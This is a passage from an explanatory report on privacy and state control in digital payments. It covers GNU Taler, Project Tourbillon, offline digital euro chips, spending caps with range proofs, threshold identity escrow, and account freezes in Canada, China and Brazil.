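Hiding only the payer would have greatly helped the Russians who donated to Alexei Navalny's foundation. If they had used blindly signed coins, investigators could have seen how much the foundation raised but would have found no list of donors to prosecute. The state could still have ordered the operator to stop paying the foundation. Taler's design therefore protects an organisation's supporters much better than the organisation itself.

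### Where Taler operates in 2026

Taler Operations AG issues Taler coins in Swiss francs to the public in Switzerland. *It's FOSS's Digital Payment System GNU Taler Gets Green Light to Operate in Switzerland* reported the company's entry into the market. A local currency in Basel also uses the software.

Taler Operations' terms of service (2025) show what anonymity means in a legal, working system. The company records the bank accounts from which customers buy coins, but says it records no data about their identity when they pay. Shops and other recipients may have to register and prove who they are. Customers can withdraw at most 2,500 francs a month and 15,000 a year. They need a Swiss mobile number to receive money from another person's wallet.

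The coins share some of the drawbacks of cash. A customer who loses her phone without a backup loses the money on it, and deposit insurance does not cover the balance. Unlike banknotes, the coins also expire after about a year, so the wallet has to go online to renew them.

The euro version has been delayed. GLS Bank, a German bank that was going to issue the coins, withdrew in January 2026 for reasons it said were unrelated to Taler. GNU Taler's *Getting ready to operate Taler in Germany* (2026) announced that a new company in Bochum, also called Taler Operations AG, would take over. The company first has to raise money and get an e-money licence from BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, and it will not set a launch date until it has the licence.

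The Swiss launch is good evidence that a company can offer payer anonymity within existing anti-money-laundering rules, at least for small sums. It is weaker evidence of what a central bank would accept for a whole country's payments.

### Project Tourbillon

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Swiss National Bank tested the idea for central banks in Project Tourbillon, which ended in 2023. The team built two prototypes with phone apps, one simulated central bank and four fictional commercial banks. Banks identified every customer before letting them use the app.

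In the first prototype, eCash 1.0, the customer's phone creates and blinds the coins. Her bank debits her account and forwards the coins to the central bank, which signs them. At the pharmacy, she scans a code and her phone sends unblinded coins to the pharmacy's bank, which passes them to the central bank for checking.

| Who | What they see at withdrawal | What they see at payment |
|---|---|---|
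| Customer's bank | Her name, the amount, the time, blinded coins | Nothing |
| Central bank | Her bank, the amount, blinded coins | The pharmacy's bank, the amount, the coins |
| Pharmacy's bank | Nothing | The pharmacy's name, the amount, the time, the coins |
| Pharmacy | Nothing | The amount, the time, the medicine, and her face if she is in the shop |

The weakness of eCash 1.0 is its vulnerability to counterfeiting. The central bank keeps a list of spent coins but has no list of the coins it has issued, because it never saw them. If a thief stole its signing key and forged coins, the central bank might not notice until suspiciously large sums came back.

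The second prototype, eCash 2.0, adds a list of valid unspent coins. The central bank accepts only coins on the list and removes each one when somebody spends it. To hide who owns which coin, customers' phones send the coins' fingerprints through a mix network, in which five computers take turns removing a layer of encryption from a batch of fingerprints and shuffling the batch. If at least one of the five keeps its shuffle secret, nobody can match the fingerprints that come out to the customers who sent them.

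BIS expects banks and the central bank to run these computers. That may protect customers from a thief or a curious employee, but a government that can give orders to all the banks could obtain every shuffle. Statistical analysis of withdrawals and payments across many batches might also identify some customers. eCash 1.0 would be safer for citizens worried about the state, though a government concerned about counterfeiting would have reason to prefer eCash 2.0.

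With ordinary cryptography, the eCash 1.0 prototype processed 2,452 transactions a second and the eCash 2.0 prototype processed 2,269, after the team improved the code and added computing power. A payment took about one second. If each of Switzerland's roughly 9 million residents made one payment a day, the system would handle an average of only about 104 a second, though it would need plenty of spare capacity for busy periods.

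A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA, so the team also tried a blind signature scheme designed to resist one. With this scheme, payments took more than five seconds, and throughput dropped to 11 transactions a second for eCash 1.0 and 20 for eCash 2.0. The summary page for BIS's *Project Tourbillon* reports that payments became five times slower and throughput fell by a factor of 200, but the throughput figure fits only eCash 1.0, where the reduction was about 223-fold. For eCash 2.0 it was about 113-fold. The quantum-safe version could handle only one coin at a time, so better software would probably recover some of the speed.

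A break in RSA, whether by a quantum computer or an attack discovered by AI, would affect the two prototypes differently. In eCash 1.0, forgers could create money, but nobody could use the break to unblind past withdrawals. In eCash 2.0, someone who had stored the traffic through the mix network could decrypt it and identify who had owned each coin. A central bank that cared mainly about the privacy of past payments would therefore have less reason to wait for faster quantum-safe signatures before using eCash 1.0.

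The legal obstacle may be more serious than the technical ones. International anti-money-laundering standards include a "travel rule", which requires banks to send the payer's details with certain payments. BIS notes that the rule could prevent payer anonymity if it applied to such a currency, but the project did not assess the law.

### Money on a chip

For the offline version of the digital euro, the ECB plans to store digital tokens in a secure element, a chip in a phone or smart card designed to resist tampering. Two people would hold their devices close together, and the tokens would move from one chip to the other without a connection to any bank. The details of the payment would stay on the two devices, and neither the payment providers nor the central banks would receive them, even later.

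Offline, the chip has to stop the same money from being spent twice, as the list of spent coins does online. When the customer pays 30 euros, her chip must delete that value as it sends it. Each chip proves to the other that it is genuine, so that the pharmacy can rely on hers to do this. Phones already have a protected area in the main processor, called a trusted execution environment, but the ECB has ruled it out because physical attacks can break it. The ECB is considering separate secure chips, secure enclaves built into a phone's hardware, and eSIMs, the built-in chips that replace removable SIM cards. It expects eSIMs to spread most widely, and wants whichever chips it uses to meet one of the highest international standards for resisting attack.

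Banks would still record when money entered or left the chip. Under the European Commission's 2023 proposal, these records would include the amount, the date and time, the account number and an identifier for the device. The customer's bank would know that she loaded 100 euros onto her phone on Monday, much as it knows about a cash machine withdrawal. It would not know that she spent 30 euros of it at the pharmacy. The pharmacy's bank would know when the pharmacy paid its offline takings into an account, but not which customers they came from.

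Mikolai Gütschow, one of the critics quoted by TU Dresden, predicts that either the copy protection or the anonymity will fail. People have broken similar protection on Blu-ray discs and smartphones, and an attacker who could make a chip create money would gain much more. His colleague Özgür Kesim adds that if payments are anonymous, the authorities won't be able to identify the attackers. The authorities would then have to accept the losses or add a way to trace payments.

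Their own system, Taler, avoids the problem by requiring at least one party to be online. Their argument is sound but limited. The pharmacy's chip has to recognise genuine chips. If each chip shows its own certificate, that certificate stays the same across payments and could be used to link a customer's purchases. If thousands of chips share one key, a thief who extracts it from a single phone can imitate all of them. Cryptographers have designed proofs that a chip belongs to the genuine group without revealing which one it is, but such a proof also makes a compromised chip indistinguishable from the others.

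The critics are less convincing about the size of the losses. A limit on how much each chip can hold or spend would slow a thief down, though it does little once the thief controls the chip that enforces it. The central bank could also compare the total loaded onto devices with the total redeemed, and a gap would show that someone had created money, but not who. Bank card chips have resisted large-scale copying fairly well for decades, although the bank that issued the card can usually check a suspicious payment online.

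The danger to privacy is that a successful attack would give officials a good reason to demand tracing, which they could add through a software update or a new generation of chips. Earlier payments that left no record would stay private, but later ones would no longer be anonymous. Offline payments also move the record from the bank to the customer's phone, so people whose phones kept a payment history would have to worry about police seizing the phone.

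### Leaks around the coin

Blind signatures hide the link between a withdrawal and a payment within the protocol, but other information, such as the amount and timing, can reveal it. If the customer withdraws exactly 30 euros at 9:00 and the pharmacy deposits 30 euros at 9:04, her anonymity set may be tiny.

*A Scalable Architecture for Electronic Payments* (2021) recommends that users wait between withdrawing money and spending it. A wallet could do this automatically by withdrawing a round sum, such as 100 euros, every Monday. Users would then have to keep more money on their phones than they needed that day, and they could lose it.

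Coin denominations can also help identify a payer. Tourbillon used coins worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, and a wallet had to exchange some of them whenever it lacked the denominations it needed. BIS acknowledges that a commercial bank and the central bank could collude to compare the denominations and times of withdrawals with those of later payments.

Network data can also identify customers. In Tourbillon, the customer's phone sends its coins directly to the pharmacy's bank, so that bank could see the phone's internet address, which a mobile operator can usually match to a subscriber. Routing the message through several relays would hide the address, but governments can block relays. BIS also warns that loyalty cards and facial recognition in shops can identify customers outside the payment system.

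The history of Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in 2016, shows how much such leaks matter. Its users can send coins through a "shielded pool", where zero-knowledge proofs hide the payer, the recipient and the amount. The proofs held up, but people used the pool carelessly. In *On the Linkability of Zcash Transactions* (2017), Jeffrey Quesnelle looked for cases where an amount entered the pool and nearly the same amount came out soon afterwards, and matched 31.5% of all the coins sent into the pool. In *An Empirical Analysis of Anonymity in Zcash* (2018), George Kappos and colleagues also identified habits of the miners and founders, who accounted for much of the pool's activity. Setting aside the transactions they could explain reduced the overall anonymity set by 69.1%.

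Most Zcash users at the time did not use the shielded pool, so those who did had fewer people to hide among. A national currency could avoid this by making anonymous payment the default. Stopping millions of people from withdrawing money just before they spend it would be much harder, so the wallet's automatic behaviour probably matters more than advice to users.

Even with these leaks, blindly signed coins protect people better than a ledger of codes. The attack by de Montjoye and colleagues worked because all of a customer's purchases carried the same code, which blindly signed coins don't have. An analyst who uses timing to identify the customer at the pharmacy learns about that purchase and any others that timing or denominations tie to the same withdrawal, but has to start again for the rest. AI could make each attempt easy, especially with camera footage and location data, but the state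 would have to collect that data about everyone.

### The perfect crime

Sebastiaan von Solms and David Naccache set out the best-known objection to untraceable money in *On Blind Signatures and Perfect Crimes* (1992). A kidnapper creates coins on his own computer, blinds them and sends the blinded numbers to the authorities. He demands that the bank sign them and publish the results, for example in a newspaper. He then copies the signatures, removes the blinding and has money that nobody can recognise. In the small example above, the bank would receive 7 and print 28, and could never tell whether the kidnapper later spent coin 5, 2 or 4.

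Banknotes are riskier for him, because police can trace them and somebody has to pick them up. Even Bitcoin leaves a public trail. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid hackers 75 bitcoins, and the FBI traced and recovered about 64 of them.

The crime depends on the kidnapper making the coins himself. If the victim's family withdraws ordinary coins and sends them to him, their wallet has the serial numbers. They can give the numbers to the bank, which can watch for the coins or refuse them. The kidnapper can avoid this by quickly exchanging the coins for new ones, so the family would have to report them first.

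A system like Taler also makes a large ransom hard to use. The kidnapper can buy things anonymously, but he has to identify himself to deposit a million francs of coins in a bank account. He could use a front business or recruit people to deposit the coins for him, as money launderers do now, but each person who helped him could lead police to him. Chaum, Grothoff and Moser claim that their design would protect society against money laundering better than banknotes do. This is plausible for payments to businesses, because a shop can hide cash takings more easily than deposited coins.

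Once the hostage is safe, the bank can take the more drastic step of canceling the key that signed the ransom and asking everyone holding coins signed with that key to exchange them. Honest customers would show the blinding factors that link their coins to their own withdrawals, while the kidnapper could link the ransom coins only to the ransom. Customers would lose the anonymity of their unspent coins, but not of those they had already spent. The kidnapper's best response would be to spend as much as possible before the bank acted.

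Withdrawal limits also help. At 2,500 francs per person per month, a family would need 400 people to withdraw a million francs in one month. The limit would prevent most private victims from paying quickly and secretly, though authorities who had decided to pay could waive it. Offline digital euros would be even less useful for a remote ransom, because the kidnapper would have to bring his phone close to the payer's.

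## Anonymity with limits: spending caps and identity escrow

Withdrawal limits make anonymous money less useful to kidnappers, but they apply only when money leaves a bank account. Some newer designs build limits into every payment, offering conditional anonymity that ends when a stated condition is met. A spending cap lets a customer pay anonymously up to a fixed total, and the system enforces the cap without revealing how much the customer has spent. With identity escrow, each payment includes the payer's encrypted name, which designated keyholders can decrypt if enough of them agree.

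### Proving that a hidden total is under the cap

Suppose everyone may spend 1,000 euros a month anonymously. The customer at the pharmacy has already spent 700 and wants to pay another 200. Her phone has to prove to the central bank that her new total is within the cap without revealing any of these amounts.

It uses commitments whose hidden amounts add up, like those in the research on the digital pound. A common type has the form gᵛhʳ, where v is the amount, r is the random number, and g and h are public. Multiplying the commitments to 700 and 200 gives:

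g⁷⁰⁰hʳ × g²⁰⁰hˢ = g⁹⁰⁰hʳ⁺ˢ

The bank now has C(900), a commitment to the new total. It then needs a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between two limits.

1. The bank divides a commitment to the cap, C(1,000), by C(900). The result is a commitment to the customer's unused allowance, which is 100.
2. Her phone writes 100 as ten binary digits, 0001100100, and sends the bank a separate commitment to each digit.
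3. The phone proves that each of these commitments contains either 0 or 1.
4. The bank combines them, counting the first digit as 512, the next as 256 and so on down to 1, and checks that they add up to the commitment from step 1.

Ten binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 1,023, so the allowance cannot be negative. If the customer tried to pay 400, her total would be 1,100 and her allowance −100, which the digits cannot represent.

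Step 3 is the zero-knowledge part. The bank sends a random challenge, and the phone must answer it for two claims, "this digit is 0" and "this digit is 1". The phone can prepare a fake answer for one claim in advance, but not for both. The bank sees two valid answers and can't tell which is fake, so it learns that one claim is true but not which one.

In this simple version, the bank would see each new total follow from the previous one, so it could link all of the customer's payments that month. In better designs, the phone proves that it holds a total the bank has signed, without showing which one, and reveals a serial number the bank has never seen. The bank adds the number to a list, much as it would for a spent coin, so the customer can't reuse her total of zero from the first day of the month.

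### Why each person can have only one allowance

If each wallet had a cap of 1,000 euros a month, a customer who could open ten wallets could spend 10,000 euros a month anonymously. To enforce a cap on each person, someone must therefore check that nobody enrols twice. Senn, Judmayer and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a comparison of 36 payment designs. A rule that applies to everyone equally, such as a ban on paying certain recipients, doesn't need this check.

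Enrolment need not reveal what a person buys later. *Privacy in digital and decentralized identity and asset transfers* (Sarencheh, 2025) describes pseudonyms that are each tied to a verified identity but that nobody can link to one another. But Senn and colleagues still list building a reliable identity system of this kind as an open problem in the field.

Even perfect enrolment would not stop people from lending their allowances. A launderer who recruits 50 people can move 50,000 euros a month through their wallets, though he has to pay them and trust them to keep quiet.

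### The ECB's anonymity vouchers

The European Central Bank tried a simpler kind of cap in 2019. Its experimental system gave each user a monthly allotment of "anonymity vouchers", which expired and could not be traded, according to the American Institute for Economic Research. If one voucher covered one euro, a customer with 1,000 vouchers could spend 1,000 euros anonymously that month by attaching vouchers to her payments. Once she ran out, her payments would go through anti-money-laundering checks.

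Nelson (2019) quotes the ECB's report as saying that vouchers enforce the spending limit "without recording the amount of CBDC that a user has spent". The design hid a customer's payments only from the central bank and other firms, because her own intermediary could still see them. Later designs use commitments and range proofs to hide payments from every institution.

### Splitting a key among five keyholders

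In an escrow system, the customer's phone encrypts her name with a public key and attaches it to the payment. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the encrypted name is the one she enrolled with, so she can't substitute someone else's. Five keyholders each have a share of the matching secret key, and any three can use their shares together to reveal the name.

The usual method hides the key in a curve. Suppose the key is 42 and the curve is 42 + 5x + 3x². The five keyholders receive its values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142. Any three points fix a curve of this type. The first three keyholders can recover the key by calculating

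3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42

With only 50 and 64, they could not work out the key, because each possible third share would give a different one. A third share of 85, for example, would give 43. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only remainders, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

The keyholders can decrypt a name without putting the key together. In threshold decryption, each applies their share to the encrypted name to produce a partial result, and combining three of these results reveals the name. The keyholders can also create their shares jointly, so that nobody ever knows the whole key. Dogan and Bicakci propose this in *KAIME* for a group of regulatory agencies.

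| | Two of the five keyholders | Three of the five keyholders |
|---|---|---|
| Collude | They can open nothing | They can open every stored payment, perhaps without anyone noticing |
| Refuse to cooperate | The other three can still open payments | Nobody can open anything, even in a murder case |
| Give way to government loyalists, who inherit their shares | The government needs one more keyholder | The government can open every stored payment, including old ones |

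Requiring all five keyholders to agree would give each one a veto, which would be good for privacy. But one lost share would seal every record permanently, and a criminal could block disclosure by bribing or threatening just one keyholder.

### Platypus and PEReDi

*Platypus* (Wüst, Kostiainen and colleagues, 2021) combines the spent-coin list of electronic cash with accounts that users keep on their own devices. When a customer pays a pharmacy, her phone and the pharmacy's device each update a hidden balance and prove the update is correct. The central bank learns neither the parties' identities nor the amount. Because all of a person's money is in one balance, the system can limit how much she holds as well as how much she sends or receives.

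*PEReDi* (2022) proposes a similar system run by several institutions. It adds identity escrow, which lets a committee of authorities reveal the details of a particular payment or trace all of a user's transactions.

| | Platypus | PEReDi |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | One central operator, and whoever ran the initial setup | Several institutions, of which only a limited minority may be corrupt |
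| Limits | Holding, sending, receiving | Holding, sending, receiving, size of each payment |
| What an auditor can open | Nothing | One payment, or one user's whole history, if enough authorities agree |
| Measured speed | Under 1,000 payments a second, in a synthetic test | None, because nobody had built it |

The Platypus setup uses secret random numbers that somebody must then delete, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs and create money. The operator is also a single point of failure, but it has no key to open payments, so a government that seized it could not read earlier ones.

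The speeds in the table come from Senn and colleagues. At 1,000 payments a second, Platypus could handle about 86 million a day, or one for every four people in the euro area. Newer designs are faster. *PayOff* (Beer, Zingg and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype offline system based on the same approach. An offline payment took about 0.3 seconds of computation on the user's device, and the central bank could process up to 5,000 payments a second with 35 processor cores.

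Range proofs alone can work at a much larger scale. *Beware the Weak Sentinel* describes adding hidden amounts and an audit of the money supply to OpenCBDC, an open-source payment processor. This cut throughput to 30% of the original, but eight machine groups could still handle about 135,000 payments a second. The system doesn't enforce personal caps or hide which payments are connected, which is harder. Senn and colleagues found that no design with such strong privacy had yet been shown to scale in practice, and Brazil's central bank had disappointing results when it tried zero-knowledge tools.

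### The argument that police and citizens can both be satisfied

Auer and colleagues describe an ideal case in which a payment system could perfectly separate criminal payments from innocent ones and protect the innocent ones unconditionally. Law-abiding people who care about privacy would then have no quarrel with the police. The authors think this is probably impossible, but conditional anonymity tries to come close. The argument for it needs five premises:

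1. Police need to know the payer in only a small share of payments.
2. A cap or a group of keyholders can pick out those payments.
3. Nobody can identify the payer in the others.
4. A later government can't easily change the cap or take over the keyholders.
5. Everyone can enrol, and nobody can enrol twice.

The first premise is plausible, since American agencies open very few of the currency reports they receive. The second is weak when applied to spending caps. At least nine CBDC projects have explored privacy for payments below a threshold, but such a threshold would have hidden both the abduction suspect's $20 payment at the gas station and the small donations to Navalny's foundation, because it separates payments only by size.

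Escrow handles the abduction better because it weakens the third premise and lets people decide after the crime which payments to open. De Simone, Goodell and Samakovitis (2026), in *Protocol-Embedded Compliance for Privacy-Preserving, Non-Custodial Digital Payments*, object that in systems with such a back door, "privacy holds only until some party chooses to look".

De Simone and colleagues also criticise designs that, like Platypus, have no back door but make users store secrets and account records. Officials could later demand these, link them to past payments and use them to coerce the user. A border guard could, for example, order her to unlock her phone. They propose money that carries signed certificates of compliance and leaves nothing on the user's phone that ties her to an earlier payment. This seems an improvement, although many wallets would probably still keep a payment history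 because customers like having one.

*Designing a Central Bank Digital Currency with Support for Cash-Like Privacy* (2022) argues, against the common view, that fully private payments can comply with anti-money-laundering rules, and proposes using zero-knowledge proofs to enforce limits on them. This would satisfy a regulator who worries mainly about large sums, but not police who want to trace small payments. Defenders of caps can reply that police already investigate crimes involving cash, which leaves no central record.

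### A government that lowers the cap

The cap is just a number in the proof. If a government lowered it from 1,000 euros to 50, the central bank could reject any proof based on the old figure. Customers would have to identify themselves for nearly everything except small purchases, and a cap of zero would end anonymous payments.

The damage would be limited because, in a system without escrow, payments already made under the old cap would stay anonymous, and because the change would be hard to hide. Every wallet needs the cap to make its proofs, so people would notice a lower one the next time they paid. Wider access to a bank database, by contrast, can stay secret for years, as it did with SWIFT.

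Designers can make the cap harder to change by building it into the proof system. In some proof systems, changing it would then require a new setup and new wallet software. But the central bank could still launch a second version and stop accepting payments from the first. Like the American reporting threshold, a fixed cap would also lose value to inflation. At 3% a year, it would lose half its value in about 23 years, unless the designers also fixed a formula to raise it.

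### An order to open everything

Escrow is more dangerous because the encrypted names already exist. A government could order the keyholders to open every payment in a country where 50 million adults each make one a day. An ordinary processor core can do roughly 10,000 of the necessary calculations a second, so each keyholder could process a day's payments in under an hour and a half. The government would need only three keyholders to consent, and AI could then search the results for opponents.

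A much narrower order could do similar harm. If the system lets keyholders trace a user, tracing a banned foundation's wallet could lead them to all its donors. The order would name only one suspect, and it might look reasonable to a keyholder who checked only the paperwork.

Some designers want the public to be able to see when keyholders open payments. *PAPR* (Gentile, David and colleagues, 2023) presents digital credentials that let auditors verify whether an authority has learned the owner's identity. An ordinary audit log offers less protection because it may miss identities read outside the official system. One way to make this verification possible is to divide the secret needed to identify the owner among people whose names the authority doesn't know, so that it must publish a request to reach them.

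Publicity would help most against a secret programme in a country with a free press. If openings rose from 40 a month to four million, journalists would ask why. Publicity would help less against a government that wants people to know it is watching, and visible openings might add to the chilling effect.

Another option is to make opening each payment expensive. Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed this for encrypted devices and messages in *Crypto Crumple Zones* (2018). Under their scheme, investigators have to do a large, costly computation to recover each key. If opening a payment cost $1,000, police could afford it in a kidnapping, but opening one day's payments in the example would cost $50 billion. The protection would weaken as computing became cheaper, so it suits records that the system soon deletes. A determined government could also still pay to identify a few hundred donors.

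### Keyholders the government controls

The choice of keyholders matters at least as much as the mathematics. Suppose they are the finance ministry, the interior ministry, the central bank, the highest court and the data protection authority. This group is less balanced than it looks, because any government controls the two ministries from its first day in office. It needs only one more keyholder, and it may be able to appoint a friendly central bank governor without breaking any law.

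Universities, lawyers' associations or foreign institutions would be harder to capture. In the euro area, the keyholders could be national central banks, so that no single government could replace enough of them by itself. Senn and colleagues make a similar case for having several central banks operate a system, but note that not all of them are entirely free from political influence. A parliament could still pass a law requiring wallets to use a new public key whose shares belonged to institutions it controlled. That would expose future payments but not, by itself, past ones.

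Past payments would be safest if the keyholders used a new key each month and destroyed their old shares after six months, as Auer and colleagues propose for a single custodian. A new government would then inherit half a year of readable records instead of decades. In a three-of-five system, at least three keyholders have to destroy their shares for this to work, because any three remaining shares can open the records. Keyholders can't prove that they kept no copies, so customers would have to trust them.

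If the old keyholders expected a hostile government to take power, three of them could also destroy their current shares. This would protect everyone's payments, including those of criminals under investigation, and the keyholders might go to prison for it.

### People without identity papers

A limit of one wallet per person requires a rule for people who can't prove who they are. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identification. Others have identification but are afraid to show it, such as migrants without a residence permit or people hiding from a violent partner who works for the police.

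A small spending allowance that requires no identity documents would reopen the loophole that enrolment was meant to close. If anyone could open a wallet with a limit of 100 euros a month, a launderer with 500 wallets could move 50,000 euros a month. Requiring a phone number would still force people to identify themselves in countries where they must show identification to buy a SIM card. Fingerprints or iris scans could detect duplicate enrolments without requiring names, but would create a sensitive new database that a government could use to identify people elsewhere.

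A charity or local council could vouch for people instead, and the central bank could accept some fraud. At 100 euros a month, the losses from one false enrolment would be small. This money would still be harder to get than cash, which people can use without enrolling.

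## Freezing, blocking and conditional money

A government can control payments without knowing what anyone buys. If a court orders a bank to freeze the account of the customer at the pharmacy, the bank can do so without looking at any purchases. Governments can also read financial records without blocking payments. American agencies, for example, search financial reports on people whose accounts they never restrict. The designs described so far mostly limit what a government can see, but its power to block payments depends more on who holds the money and who has to approve each payment.

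### Five kinds of control

Freezing stops a person from using money she already has. Refusal of service means a bank or wallet provider won't open an account for her or let her withdraw money. A provider can do this without a government order. Brito describes banks closing the accounts of charities that work in war zones, with no explanation and no real appeal, because anti-money-laundering rules make such customers risky. A holding limit caps how much money a person can have. Expiry makes money worthless after a set date, and a purpose limit restricts where she can spend money or what she can buy with it. People who worry about "programmable money" usually mean expiry and purpose limits.

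Who can freeze, block or set conditions on money depends on whether it is a ledger entry, a blindly signed coin like GNU Taler's, or a value stored on an offline chip.

| Control | Account-based ledger | Blindly signed coins | Offline chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | The bank or the ledger's operator | Nobody, unless the issuer knows the coins' serial numbers | Nobody while the chip stays offline; whoever controls its software once it reconnects |
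| Refusal of service | The bank | The bank or issuer, at withdrawal | The firm that supplies or loads the device |
| Holding limit | The bank or the ledger's operator | Nobody directly, though the bank can limit withdrawals | The chip |
| Expiry | The ledger's operator | The issuer, by retiring a signing key | The chip, if it has a reliable clock |
| Purpose limit | The bank or operator, if it knows what the payee sells | The issuer, by deciding which shops may redeem certain coins | The chip, if the payee's chip shows the type of business |

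A government could restrict anonymous coins without knowing who holds them. It could have the issuer sign welfare payments with a separate key and redeem those coins only from registered food shops. It would not learn which recipient made which purchase, but no recipient could spend the coins on a bus ticket. It could also retire a key early, making every coin signed with it worthless. India did something similar with cash in November 2016, when it cancelled its 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, about 86% of the currency by value. People had to take the notes to a bank even though the notes were anonymous.

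### Canada's freezes in 2022

In late January 2022, protesters against Covid-19 rules drove hundreds of vehicles to Ottawa, and many stayed in the city centre for about three weeks. Other protesters blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government declared a public order emergency, using the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988.

The financial rules followed a day later in the Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022). It applied to any "designated person", meaning anyone who took part "directly or indirectly" in the banned protests or in supporting them. Banks, credit unions, insurers, crowdfunding sites and payment firms had to stop dealing with these people immediately. They also had to check continually whether they held any of their property, and tell the police or the intelligence service what they found. They did not need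 a court order, and nobody could sue them for complying.

Most of the names came from the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, gathered them from its own intelligence and that of the Ontario and Ottawa police, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (RCMP, 2022) said the list covered "influencers" in the Ottawa protest and the owners or drivers of vehicles who refused to leave. The RCMP said it never gave banks a list of donors. Officers told members of Parliament that they had phoned some people to warn them before passing on their details.

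The House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Invocation of the Emergencies Act and Related Measures* (2022) reports that the RCMP shared people's names, sex, height and previous dealings with the police, and whether they were suspects or witnesses in other crimes. It is hard to see why a bank would need to know that a customer had witnessed a crime.

The banks compared the names with their own records. The Canadian Bankers Association explained in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Evidence* (2022) that the banks also froze some accounts of people not on the list, because their usual monitoring suggested these customers were involved. The Department of Finance said algorithms carried out the banks' internal checks.

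The RCMP counted at least 257 frozen accounts, which the Department of Finance valued at about 7.8 million Canadian dollars in total, an average of roughly $30,000. The six largest banks held 180 of the accounts. The police had given financial firms information on 57 people and organisations, along with 170 Bitcoin addresses linked to a fundraising campaign.

Some people who lost access to their money had nothing to do with the protests. When a bank froze a joint account, it froze the whole account, including the share of a spouse who had stayed at home. The Order had no exceptions for rent or child support. The Department of Finance said it had told banks to use their judgment about child support, but the bankers' association recalled only that it had asked for humanitarian exceptions and that the Order ended before the department decided. A customer who thought there had been a mistake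 could call her bank, which would probably refer her to the police.

Banks began to unfreeze accounts on 21 February, and the government revoked the Order two days later. The Department of Finance argued that emergency powers were the only effective way to end the blockades. It is hard to know how much the freezes helped, because police cleared central Ottawa in the same week. A government official acknowledged to the committee that courts could already freeze money. The Order's main practical advantage was that police could send names straight to the banks.

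### What the Canadian courts decided

The Act requires a public inquiry after each use. The commissioner of the first inquiry, Paul Rouleau, found in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold for using the Act, according to CTV News' *Read the full transcript of Emergencies Act inquiry commissioner Paul Rouleau's statement*. He also considered the freezes appropriate but wanted people to have a clearer way to get their accounts back after they left the protest, as reported in The Post Millennial's *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, report concludes*.

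The courts have so far disagreed with him. In January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that the declaration of an emergency was unreasonable and that the financial measures breached section 8 of Canada's Charter of Rights, which protects against unreasonable search and seizure. Superintendent Denis Beaudoin, who oversaw the freezes for the RCMP, had admitted in cross-examination that his officers required only "bare belief" instead of either of the usual legal standards, reasonable grounds or reasonable suspicion. Justice Richard Mosley accepted that cutting off the blockades' funding was an important aim, but found that the government had applied the measures nationwide without showing a need to, and had less intrusive options.

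The government appealed and lost. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026), published on 16 January, confirmed that the government had exceeded its legal authority and breached section 8. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October to hear a further appeal, according to its docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The parties and interveners will file arguments until May 2027, and there is no hearing date yet.

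The two courts described the breach of section 8 differently. Section 8 protects privacy and not property, so the government argued that a freeze was not a "seizure". Justice Mosley had "considerable difficulty" with this argument, since most people would think that a bank account they couldn't use had been seized. He found a breach because no objective standard had to be met before accounts were frozen. The appeal court's summary instead attributes the breach to the rules that made banks disclose customers' information without a warrant. If the Supreme Court follows the appeal court, Canadians will have firmer constitutional protection against banks disclosing their financial information to the police than against the police having banks freeze their accounts.

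The rulings may deter a future government, but they came too late to help the people affected. The Order lasted nine days, and the first ruling came almost two years later. The rulings were also unusual. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a commentary by a legal scholar who assisted one of the challengers' lawyers, notes that judges in common law countries have usually deferred to governments that declare emergencies.

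### Expiring money in China and freeze functions in Brazil

In October 2020, China tested money that expires. Shenzhen gave 200 yuan each to 50,000 residents chosen by lottery, in e-CNY, the central bank's digital currency. They had a week to spend it at about 3,400 shops in one district, and the organisers took back whatever was left. The winners spent about 8.8 million of the 10 million yuan.

This trial is weak evidence that China intends to make people's savings expire, though critics often cite it as proof. The money was a gift meant to attract users, much like a shop voucher, and the winners' own money did not expire. The trial does show that the system can enforce a deadline and a list of approved shops at the same time. According to the central bank's 2021 white paper, the e-CNY can also run smart contracts (programs that make payments automatically when conditions are met), provided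 they don't impair its functions as money.

Freezing an e-CNY wallet requires no new technology, because banks run the wallets and Chinese police can order banks to freeze funds. The basic wallet's limited anonymity doesn't protect against freezing, since a bank can disable a wallet without knowing whose it is. The same is true of any system that replaces names with stable codes.

Brazil's central bank published software for the pilot of its digital currency, Drex, in July 2023. Pedro Magalhães, a developer outside the bank, read the code and soon pointed out that anyone with the right permissions could, without the owner's signature, disable an account, freeze part of its balance, move money out of it or destroy the money.

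These functions have ordinary uses. Brazilian judges already freeze bank accounts electronically to collect debts, and a lender may want to lock money that a borrower has pledged. The pilot posed no danger to the public because it involved about 70 firms and simulated customers, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *Brazil CBDC Tracker*. In 2025 the central bank decided to shut down the blockchain-based part of Drex, citing maintenance costs and unresolved privacy problems. The published code was still useful because it let Brazilians argue about specific powers, such as moving other people's money, and who should hold them, before anyone depended on the system.

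### What EU law would allow

The European Commission's 2023 proposal states that the digital euro "shall not be programmable money", which it defines as money with built-in logic that stops one unit from being fully interchangeable with another. A digital euro that people could spend only on food would break this rule. The proposal does allow conditional payments, in which the payer and the payee agree in advance on what will trigger a transfer, such as the delivery of a parcel. The condition applies to one payment, and the money stays unrestricted.

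Holding limits would be part of the design from the start, mainly to stop people from moving so much money out of ordinary bank accounts that banks run short of funds. The European Parliament's economic committee wants an overall ceiling on the limits, which the Commission would set on the ECB's recommendation and review at least every two years. A customer who reached her limit could still keep the rest of her money in a bank account, so the limit would restrict her very little while she had that alternative.

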